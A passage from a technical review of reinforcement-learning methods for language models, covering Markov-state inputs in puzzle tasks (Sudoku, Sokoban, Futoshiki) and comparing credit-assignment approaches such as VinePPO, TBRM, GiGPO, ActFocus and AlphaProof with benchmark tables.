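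The propositions can explain only the smaller of these two gains, which comes from removing the history. They don't explain why adding the boards helps. In these puzzles the starting board and the moves determine every later board, so a record of boards and moves has exactly as many possible histories as a record of moves alone, and $C_{\text{hist}}$ is the same for both.

Yuan and Xie also tested what the state-action-sequence models had learned to use, by removing part of the input from the trained Qwen3-4B models.

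| Input at test time | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and moves | 89.1 | 58.2 | 44.2 |
| History without the current board | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Current board without the history | 39.2 | 3.1 | 26.6 |

They conclude that the models rely mainly on the current board. This is reasonable for Sudoku and Futoshiki, but on Sokoban, removing the history did almost as much harm as removing the board. The current board contains everything a player needs, so a model that had learned to ignore the rest should have kept most of its score. Either the Sokoban model had come to depend on redundant information, or it failed because the shorter prompt was too unfamiliar.

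Removing the history also makes the prompt much shorter, since the full record contains eleven boards after ten moves. We can't tell from these experiments whether the models gain from having fewer distinct inputs, as the theory suggests, or from shorter prompts. Padding the board-only prompt with unrelated text to the length of the full record would help separate the two explanations.

### Ideal advantages

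A poor input could make it harder to find solutions, to work out which moves deserve credit, or to apply what the model has learned to new positions. Yuan and Xie tried to isolate the last effect by replacing GRPO's advantages with the optimal advantage of each move.

For Sudoku and Futoshiki, a rule-based program gave a move an advantage of 0 if the puzzle could still be solved and −1 if it could not, so the training signal consisted only of negative weights on wrong moves. For Sokoban, the program searched for the shortest solution before and after each move and based the advantage on the difference in length. These runs skipped the initial SFT, and the Sokoban puzzles were easier, needing at least two to four moves. The table gives average success in percent.

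| Model and puzzle | Moves only | Boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 90.8 | 94.0 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, easier Sokoban | 18.2 | 19.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 54.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 28.9 | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easier Sokoban | 0.2 | 0.2 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 44.1 | 51.9 | 54.2 |

The board-only model beat the moves-only model in every row, even though both received perfect credit for each move. Yuan and Xie attribute the remaining differences to generalisation, because the board-only model automatically treats all histories that lead to the same board alike.

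The table also shows how much the sparse reward limited the moves-only model. On Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B with moves only went from 0.1 percent with outcome rewards to 54.8 percent with ideal advantages, and its gap to the board-only model shrank from 75 points to 10. For that model and puzzle, giving the model the move history instead of the board did serious harm mainly when the reward was also sparse. The runs also differed in their initial SFT, so the improvement may not be due to the reward alone.

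On Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B did not benefit from having the boards in its prompt until the history was removed. In the main experiment, by contrast, adding the boards while keeping the history produced most of Qwen3-4B's gain.

### The initial SFT

In the last ablation, Yuan and Xie varied the amount of SFT before GRPO for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku. They used a larger set of 18,000 examples, saved the model after 21, 43, 64, 86 and 100 percent of the SFT steps, and ran GRPO from each checkpoint.

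When GRPO started after 21 percent of the SFT, none of the three models ever earned a reward. When it started after 43 percent, both models that saw the boards began to improve, while the moves-only model stayed at zero. Even after all of the SFT, GRPO didn't bring the moves-only model up to the level that the board-only model reached from the 43 percent checkpoint. With more SFT, the model that saw both boards and moves caught up with the board-only model.

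A model that sees the board needs less preparation to produce the first success that GRPO depends on. This is enough to explain why two models can look similar before GRPO and perform very differently after it. The state-action-sequence model catches up, which also suggests that enough examples can teach a model to cope with the redundant history, at least on Sudoku.

### Loss, information or input size

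Yuan and Xie's results leave three possible explanations for what held back the other models but not the Markov models, and the loss is the easiest to rule out. All three kinds of model were trained with GRPO, so the update had the same form. The batch sizes also suggest that most runs made only one update per round of sampling. The conditions for equivalence with supervised learning therefore held about as well for the Markov models as they ever do, and those models still raised pass@128 on Sokoban, from 28 to 81 percent in one case and from 14 to 93 percent in another.

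Missing information is a more accurate explanation, but not strictly correct, because the moves-only prompt completely determines the current board. The model has to reconstruct the board from the moves, and without written reasoning it has to do so inside the network each time it chooses a move.

How hard it is to work out the current state from the list of moves depends on the puzzle. A Sudoku or Futoshiki move names a cell and a digit, so the model can find what is in a cell by looking up that cell in the list. A Sokoban move is only a direction, so to know where the boxes are, the model has to trace the player's path from the starting position, checking for walls and boxes at each step.

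Yuan and Xie's experiments with SFT alone fit this explanation. They trained the models on 18,000 to 32,000 examples per puzzle, several times as many as in the brief SFT. The table compares the average success of these models with the earlier GRPO results.

| Model and puzzle | Moves only, larger SFT | Moves only, GRPO | Board only, larger SFT | Board only, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 76.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 97.1 |
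| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.2 | 2.3 | 56.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 57.9 | 0.1 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 48.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 5.3 | 1.0 | 52.5 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 12.4 | 61.3 | 36.6 | 79.8 |

On Sokoban, models given only the moves did badly under both SFT and GRPO, while the SFT model given the current board succeeded in more than half of its attempts. The difficulty of tracking the boxes is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning. On Futoshiki, SFT raised Qwen3-4B to 57.9 percent with only the moves, close to the 62.5 percent it reached with the board. A network of this size can evidently play from a list of moves, so GRPO's 0.1 percent on the same puzzle was a failure to learn rather than a limit on what the network could represent.

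The larger SFT alone came close to or exceeded the GRPO result that broke the "ceiling". On Sokoban, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@128 of 79 percent after SFT on moves only and 94 percent after SFT on the current board, compared with 81 percent after GRPO on the current board. Yuan and Xie did not run GRPO from these stronger Sokoban models. The moves-only model succeeded in roughly one attempt in fifty, so it would at least have had some successes to learn from.

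One result is evidence for a special connection between reinforcement learning and compact states. GRPO beat the larger SFT in every row, by 13 to 43 points, when the model was given the current board, but its results were erratic when the model was given only the moves. Yuan and Xie attribute this to GRPO's need to explore. SFT gets good moves from its examples, but GRPO has to find them, and every mistake the model makes about the current board makes it less likely to find them.

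The third explanation, the size of the input space, can explain the further gain from removing the history, which averages about a third of the total gain, though shorter prompts could explain that too. It can't explain why the boards helped while the history was still in the prompt.

The Markov models benefit mostly from not having to reconstruct the board. This is a useful gain, but it doesn't follow that "history-as-state" limits language models that reason in text. Yuan and Xie switched written reasoning off because a model that reasons forecasts later boards by itself, which defeats the purpose of solving the puzzle one move at a time. An ordinary reasoning model can get around the problem in the same way, by writing down the current board so that the history contains the state.

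The most direct test of the equivalence would be to train a board-only model by signed filtered SFT, using its own checked attempts instead of outside examples, but this has not been done. Because the update is so close to GRPO's, the model should gain about as much from seeing the board as one trained with GRPO. If it did not, something about GRPO other than the state would have to explain the difference.

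*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the best policy acting on an ideal summary of the past earns exactly as much reward as the best policy using the whole history. In theory, a compact state makes a good policy easier to learn but doesn't raise the maximum reward. A real network may still do better with the state, because the best history-based policy may require more computation than the network can do before each move.

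### Models that write down the board

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models that could reason before acting. The models played a small, one-box version of Sokoban. They saw the board at every turn, and the earlier turns stayed in the context. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percent.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
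|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| PPO | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| PPO with coordinates added to the board | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| SPA (SFT on board prediction, then PPO with coordinates) | 59.8 | 69.5 |

Ordinary PPO reduced the range of problems this model could solve, even though its prompt included the current board. Adding the coordinates of the player, the box and the target doubled its success rate. The board already shows these positions, so the gain came from making the state easier to read. When Chen and colleagues replaced the coordinates with random ones, training collapsed.

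In their full method, SPA, the model first plays the game and, before each move, writes down the current board and the board it expects next. The researchers replace these boards with the correct ones from the simulator, fine-tune the model on the result and then continue with PPO. Pass@8 rose well above the untrained model's level, even though the history was still the state. This is strong evidence against the idea that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve only after the history is removed.

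When the model trained on its own, often mistaken, descriptions instead of the correct boards, pass@1 fell to 39.2 percent. SPA thus depends on accurate information from outside, as Yuan and Xie's transition models do. The results also come from single runs. The coordinates alone did not help every model, and they lowered Qwen2.5-3B's pass@1 on Sokoban from 31.4 to 26.2 percent.

### When the history helps

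*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Yuan and Xie's result in a version of Sokoban that shows the board as an image. An agent that saw only the current image barely improved during reinforcement learning, while agents that also saw the last two or four turns learned well. In Minesweeper and the number game 2048, seeing earlier turns made learning faster. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, all agents ended up close to the best possible score.

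A picture of the whole Sokoban board is a Markov state, just as a text grid is. Meng and colleagues explain that without seeing the results of its recent moves, the agent couldn't tell which pushes had left a box stuck. A player who knew the rules and read every image correctly wouldn't need to see those results. These agents apparently did neither reliably, since adding the rules to the prompt made a large difference in Sokoban, and text captions improved learning in all four tasks where the researchers tried them. Yuan and Xie's models had learned the effects of moves from examples before GRPO began, so they had less to gain from seeing recent turns.

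*Beyond Markovian* makes a related theoretical objection. A policy that depends on the past only through the state gains nothing from adding reflections to its context, because they leave the state unchanged. Reflection makes sense when the model is uncertain about the problem and can learn from its earlier attempts. The state would then have to include what the model has learned as well as the position on the board.

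The same issue arises in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where the agent sees only part of the house at a time. In *RLiD* (2026), a small model that remembered only its last two steps often circled among three or four places without opening other cabinets. After 40 rounds of training, the model succeeded 79.9 percent of the time with a program that tracked the state for it, and 52.2 percent without. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 97.8 versus 91.8 percent, so the explicit state mostly saved training time. In another comparison, with six steps of history, the scores after 40 rounds were almost the same with and without the program, although those runs also differed in other details.

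Removing history seems to matter less for a model that is no longer learning. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and searched for short programs that update a compact state after each step. The compact states cut the agent's average input by up to 71 percent on ALFWorld and 57 percent on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. Across ten groups of tasks, success rose by 1.7 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). The agent evidently didn't need most of its history, but having it in the prompt did little harm.

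## Other changes to credit, environment and data

Yuan and Xie's method needs something that can compute the next board, but most reasoning in words doesn't involve a board. Other researchers let the model write its own state, or they keep the usual state and change how the algorithm assigns credit, how it uses the environment, or where the training answers come from.

### Carrying a short text forward

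*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) introduces Delethink, a method that limits how much of its own reasoning a model can read at once. The model writes 8,000 tokens, and the training code then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens before the next deletion. In five chunks, it can write 24,000 tokens while reading only about 8,000 at a time.

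The rest of the method is GRPO. It gives every token in every chunk the advantage computed for the whole attempt, so the update is still a weighted log-likelihood. The only difference is that each token's probability depends on a shorter text.

The researchers used Delethink to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 competition problems and compared it with a model trained the ordinary way, with the same limit of 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and each training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5. When both models were allowed to write more than they had in training, the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the other stopped improving near its training limit. Delethink saves more computation on longer reasoning, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length of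 the text a model reads. For reasoning that averages about 94,000 tokens, they estimate that Delethink would take 7 months on one H100 chip instead of 27.

Deleting most of the history therefore did not reduce accuracy in mathematics. Even before training, the model did nearly as well with deletions as without them, presumably because it tends to restate the results it still needs. The comparison used single-attempt accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Delethink increases the number of problems the model can solve at all.

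Delethink's state is short, but two attempts will practically never carry forward the same 4,000 tokens, whereas different sequences of moves in sudoku can reach the same grid. The method saves computation without merging histories, so Yuan and Xie's argument about coverage gives little reason to expect it to help.

The short carried text may also leave out something important. In a crossword, the model has to keep track of every word it has filled in. Aghajohari and colleagues tested two larger models, without any Delethink training, on crosswords. The models did about as well with deletions as without on 7 by 7 grids, but worse on 14 by 14 grids, because the filled-in words could exceed what the carried text could hold.

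Strictly speaking, the shortened text is still a Markov state in this setting, for the same reason the full history is. The deletion removes facts that a better policy would have used, but those facts are not stored anywhere outside the text either.

Many agents that act on the outside world replace old messages with a summary when their context fills up. Suppose an agent changes a setting in a configuration file and the summary doesn't mention it. The next test result still depends on that setting, so two agents with identical summaries can run the same command and get different results. The summary is then not a Markov state, and the agent faces a partially observable problem. Training with a final reward can favour better summaries, but the reward does not identify which omission caused a failure.

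### Values for unfinished solutions

PPO keeps the whole text as the state, but its value network's estimates of the chance of success, $V(s_t)$, give each token its own credit. Shen and colleagues derive the credit from the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With no discount ($\gamma = 1$) and a reward only at the end, the temporal-difference error at each token is the change in the estimated chance of success. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method in PPO, adds up these errors from the current token onwards and shrinks each later one by a further factor of $\lambda$. A token gets credit only for the immediate change when $\lambda = 0$, and for the final reward minus $V(s_t)$ when $\lambda = 1$.

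Suppose a model solves a problem 25 percent of the time. In one attempt it finds the right method but makes an arithmetic error and gives a wrong answer. The last column shows GRPO's weight before division by the standard deviation.

| Step | Chance of success before and after | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the method | 0.25 → 0.80 | +0.55 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
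| Makes the error | 0.80 → 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.25 |
| Writes the answer | 0.10 → 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

Only $\lambda = 0$ gives positive credit to the good step in this failed attempt. All three methods raise the chance of success on average, since shared credit is unbiased, but $\lambda = 0$ does so with less noise if the value estimates are right.

In practice, value networks' estimates are often wrong. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked the value network of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They measured the true chance of success at each step by having the model finish the solution 256 times from that point. The network's estimates came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65 percent of the time. For most of the training run, it picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. Its errors were also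 larger later in the solution, where the text was less like its training data.

VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. At the end of each reasoning step, the current model finishes the solution nine times, and the share of correct answers serves as the value. The state is just text, so the training code can return to any point by feeding the model the same text again, which is harder to do with a robot.

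VinePPO's extra sampling made each iteration up to five times slower with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow with a 7-billion-parameter one. But it needed far fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger. It also beat GRPO and an iterative form of filtered SFT on the test problems. All methods trained on the same number of attempts, but that number excludes VinePPO's extra continuations, so the timing comparison with PPO is fairer.

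Nine samples give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so much of the credit assigned to any single step is noise.

Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* that this noise can outweigh the benefit. With eight continuations per position, the estimated advantages of early tokens often had the wrong sign, and training on them did worse than plain GRPO. Unlike VinePPO, their method compared the estimates within a group. If that comparison divides by the standard deviation, it could amplify the noise. When several openings are equally good, their estimates differ only by chance, and the division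 enlarges those differences to the size of real ones.

Their own method estimates a value at only one point per problem. The model writes an opening and then several continuations of it, which determine the opening's reward and also train the model by GRPO. Each continuation starts from a prompt that repeats the problem after the opening, which lets the model ignore a bad start. Average scores were higher than those of the best competing methods, by 3.9 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.2 percent on Llama-3.2-3B.

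Using the answers that models write down while reasoning is a way to assign credit with fewer resources. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH, a method that compares each of these answers with the reference answer. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, DASH rewards the text that led to the right answer and penalises the text that led away from it. On four mathematics benchmarks, adding DASH raised the average score from 56.95 to 57.48 percent with GRPO, and from 58.13 to 59.45 percent with Dr. GRPO.

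The separate credit for each segment may explain little of these gains. DASH also gives partial reward to failed attempts that contained the right answer at some point. Without this partial reward, the GRPO version fell to 54.6 percent, below plain GRPO.

A model can learn to judge individual steps even when every token receives the same credit. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a model read a solution, reasoned about it, labelled each step as right or wrong, and then judged the whole solution. GRPO rewarded only the final judgement and gave every token the same advantage. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Such a model could supply step-level rewards for training others, but Fan and colleagues did not test that use in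 this paper.

### Fitting values instead of raising likelihoods

All the credit methods described so far produce weighted log-likelihoods. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TBRM, a method that uses a different loss. TBRM builds on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides for any given set of value estimates.

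An older approach squares the residual at every step. TBRM first adds up the residuals over the whole response, which cancels the values of all the states in between, and then squares the sum. Written with the KL penalty, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(y)^2\big], \qquad \delta(y) = V_\theta(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

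The method computes the value of the prompt, $V_\theta(x)$, from the logits for the first token, so it needs no second network. It also needs only one response per prompt and doesn't use importance ratios or clipping.

The loss is zero at the best penalised policy. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, that policy gives A a probability of 0.57 and C a probability of 0.29, and the right value for the prompt is 0.95. A is 2.85 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the logarithm of 2.85 is 1.05, so A's residual is $0.95 + 1.05 - 2 = 0$. For C, the corresponding logarithm is $-0.95$, so the residual is $0.95 - 0.95 - 0 = 0$.

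A squared error looks nothing like SFT, but its gradient is more familiar. One step of gradient descent on a sampled response changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\Big[\,r - \beta V_\theta(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta V_\theta(x)\big)$$

The square bracket is the weight that a response gets in a policy gradient with a KL penalty and $\beta V_\theta(x)$ as the baseline. On fresh samples, TBRM therefore moves the likelihoods of responses in the same average direction as penalised REINFORCE. It departs from the weighted log-likelihood only through the additional term, $\nabla_\theta V_\theta(x)$, which improves the value estimate.

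The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the scores that Yuan and colleagues report for two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

TBRM led by about one point at each number of responses per prompt, a gap small enough to be chance. With one response per prompt, it came within 1.3 points of GRPO and trained 3.1 times as fast on the 7B model. One would expect similar scores from the gradient.

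The larger difference should appear when training on old samples. TBRM can in theory learn from data generated by any policy, for the same reason that a KL penalty can make old samples safer. Yuan and colleagues prove this, but their experiments drew each batch from the current model. Their guarantee also contains a coverage factor, which grows when the data rarely include what the policies under consideration would do. If no sample solves a problem, training with a squared-error loss doesn't provide the solution.

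The method relies on deterministic transitions. If a tool returns unpredictable results, the squared residual includes the tool's randomness as well as the model's error. Removing that randomness from a one-step residual requires two independent samples of what follows the same action, which is known as the double sampling problem. Text generation doesn't have this problem because appending a token always has the same result, although *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) credits TBRM's use of whole responses with avoiding it.

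### Agents that revisit the same state

An agent in a simulated house or an online shop often returns to a state it has already seen. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that makes use of these repeats. It runs eight attempts at the same task, finds environment states that occur more than once, and compares the actions taken from each.

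Suppose two agents reach the same page of search results in a shop. One clicks the wrong item, comes back, clicks the right item and completes the purchase. The other goes to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount of 10 percent per step, the three choices made on the first page might earn returns of 0.73 for the wrong item, 0.90 for the right one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their average gives step-level advantages of +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54. The right item gets the highest advantage, but the wrong one still gets a positive advantage because the agent that clicked it went on to buy the right item. More attempts would make such errors in credit rarer.

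GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. According to *State2State* (2026), the sum then weights each action in a clipped objective similar to GRPO's. The table shows average success rates (%) over three runs on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The GiGPO runs did not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | 1.5B, ALFWorld | 1.5B, WebShop | 7B, ALFWorld | 7B, WebShop |
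|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO's gains of 9 to 13 points over GRPO are much larger than those from step-level credit in mathematics, and the extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute iteration. More than 65 percent of the state groups in ALFWorld contained more than one visit. If no state recurs, GiGPO becomes GRPO. In a written solution, two attempts share a state only while their texts are identical, as in Sullivan and Koller's analysis of shared openings.

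Yuan and Xie did not test this use of compact states. The environment's state helps calculate the weights, and the model can still read its history. The method works less well when different situations look alike. *TAPO* (2026) describes the groups as steps with the same observation, but an agent that sees the same kitchen twice, for example, may be holding an apple the second time. The comparison then mixes easy and hard situations, which makes the credit noisier.

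*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the token weights without comparing states. Agents usually write long reasoning before each short command, and only the command affects the environment. In Sokoban, commands made up 4 percent of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens. Weighting all tokens equally therefore directs most of the update at the reasoning.

The ActFocus method multiplies the weight of reasoning tokens by a number below 1. With a factor of 0.1, command tokens' share of the total weight in Sokoban rises from 4 to at least 29 percent. ActFocus also gives command tokens extra weight where a frozen copy of the model has a high "energy", a quantity calculated from its logits that the researchers use as a sign of uncertainty. These factors depend only on the text before the token. They don't change the direction of each token's average update, but they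 change how much each token counts where updates conflict.

The next table shows success at the end of PPO training, in percent. For WebShop, success means buying a product that matches the instructions.

| Model and task | Equal weights | ActFocus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, Sokoban | 26.2 | 37.5 |
| 3B, FrozenLake | 16.6 | 27.0 |
| 1.5B, Sudoku | 81.2 | 95.7 |
| 0.5B, Sudoku | 16.2 | 81.4 |
| 3B, WebShop | 22.7 | 36.7 |

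Adding ActFocus to GRPO improved results by 63.7 points in one case. Part of this gap arose because plain GRPO often learned a useful policy and then lost it late in training, so comparing them at the final step exaggerates how much better ActFocus learns.

He and colleagues argue that the learning signal is concentrated in the commands. Their evidence is that the energy of command tokens correlates with how much the reward varies between attempts at the same task (0.54), while the energy of reasoning tokens does not. The correlation shows where uncertainty coincides with mixed results, but the reasoning still determines which command the model writes. When they gave reasoning no weight on WebShop, training eventually collapsed.

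### Search and exploration

Better credit assignment helps a model learn from the successes it samples. An algorithm has to change how it generates data to produce successes that the model would seldom sample.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, does this for mathematics by searching for proofs in Lean. Lean makes the state explicit by listing, after each step, the statements that remain to be proved and the facts available for proving them. Different sequences of steps can lead to the same state. As in AlphaZero, a network guides the search and learns from it.

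Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model proposes the right one 10 percent of the time at each step. It would write the whole proof once in ten billion attempts on average. If a search could identify each right step, it would need about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Real search saves less, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. The network has to estimate usefulness, and a poor estimate can send the search in the wrong direction.

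AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean. For each of the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variants and trained on them before returning to the original. This curriculum needs no solutions from a teacher. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, after days of computation. As with AlphaZero, the result doesn't isolate the contribution of the explicit state.

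A simpler way to change the data is to add an exploration bonus, which rewards the model for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common form is $c/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

This count-based bonus fails if the state is the whole text. Almost every finished response is new, so its count is 1 and it gets the same bonus as the others. GRPO then removes that bonus when it subtracts the group's mean reward. The bonus needs to count a coarser feature that responses can share, such as the method used or the final answer. A compact state is useful for this even if the model never reads it.

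Another difficulty is that GRPO's normalisation can magnify a small bonus for rare methods. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, seven use one method and one uses another. Without the bonus, the group has no effect on training. With it, the rare method gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, however small $c$ is, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The rare method is then reinforced as strongly as the only correct response in a group would be. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a small bonus has only a small effect.

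A bonus changes the reward, but the update is still a weighted log-likelihood. The bonus can make a rare approach common enough to succeed eventually, but only if the model samples that approach at least once or learns something similar on another problem. Zhu and colleagues use a related method to get a signal from groups without a success. They rank the wrong answers by early uncertainty, which raised pass@256 on AIME.

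### The formulations compared

The table compares these proposals with Yuan and Xie's. The third column shows whether each method itself helps the model reach responses it seldom samples, leaving aside what the model learns on other problems.

| Formulation and premise changed | Still a weighted log-likelihood? | Reaches seldom-sampled responses? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current board (Yuan and Xie): the model reads a compact state | Yes | Indirectly, by making good moves easier to find | Large gains in pass@128 in three of six cases |
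| Delethink: the model reads only recent text | Yes | Not shown | Higher accuracy than ordinary training at lower cost, but weaker on large crosswords |
| PPO's value network: each token has its own credit | Yes | No | Near chance at picking the best next step |
| VinePPO: restarts supply the values | Yes | No, since the extra samples only estimate values | PPO's best accuracy in one to two thirds of the time |
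| DASH: answers along the way determine credit | Yes | No | Average gains of 0.5 and 1.3 points, which depend on partial rewards |
| TBRM: the model fits values | In part, with an added value term | No | About one point better than PPO and GRPO |
| GiGPO: repeated environment states determine credit | Yes | No | Gains of 9 to 13 points over GRPO |
| ActFocus: commands count more than reasoning | Yes | No | Gains of 10 to 65 points over PPO in the runs listed above |
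| AlphaProof: search produces the training data | Yes for the choice of steps, if trained as in AlphaZero | Yes, if the search can recognise progress | Three of five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad |
| Exploration bonus: novelty earns a reward | Yes | In part, once the model has sampled a rare approach | Indirect, from Zhu and colleagues' ranking of wrong answers |
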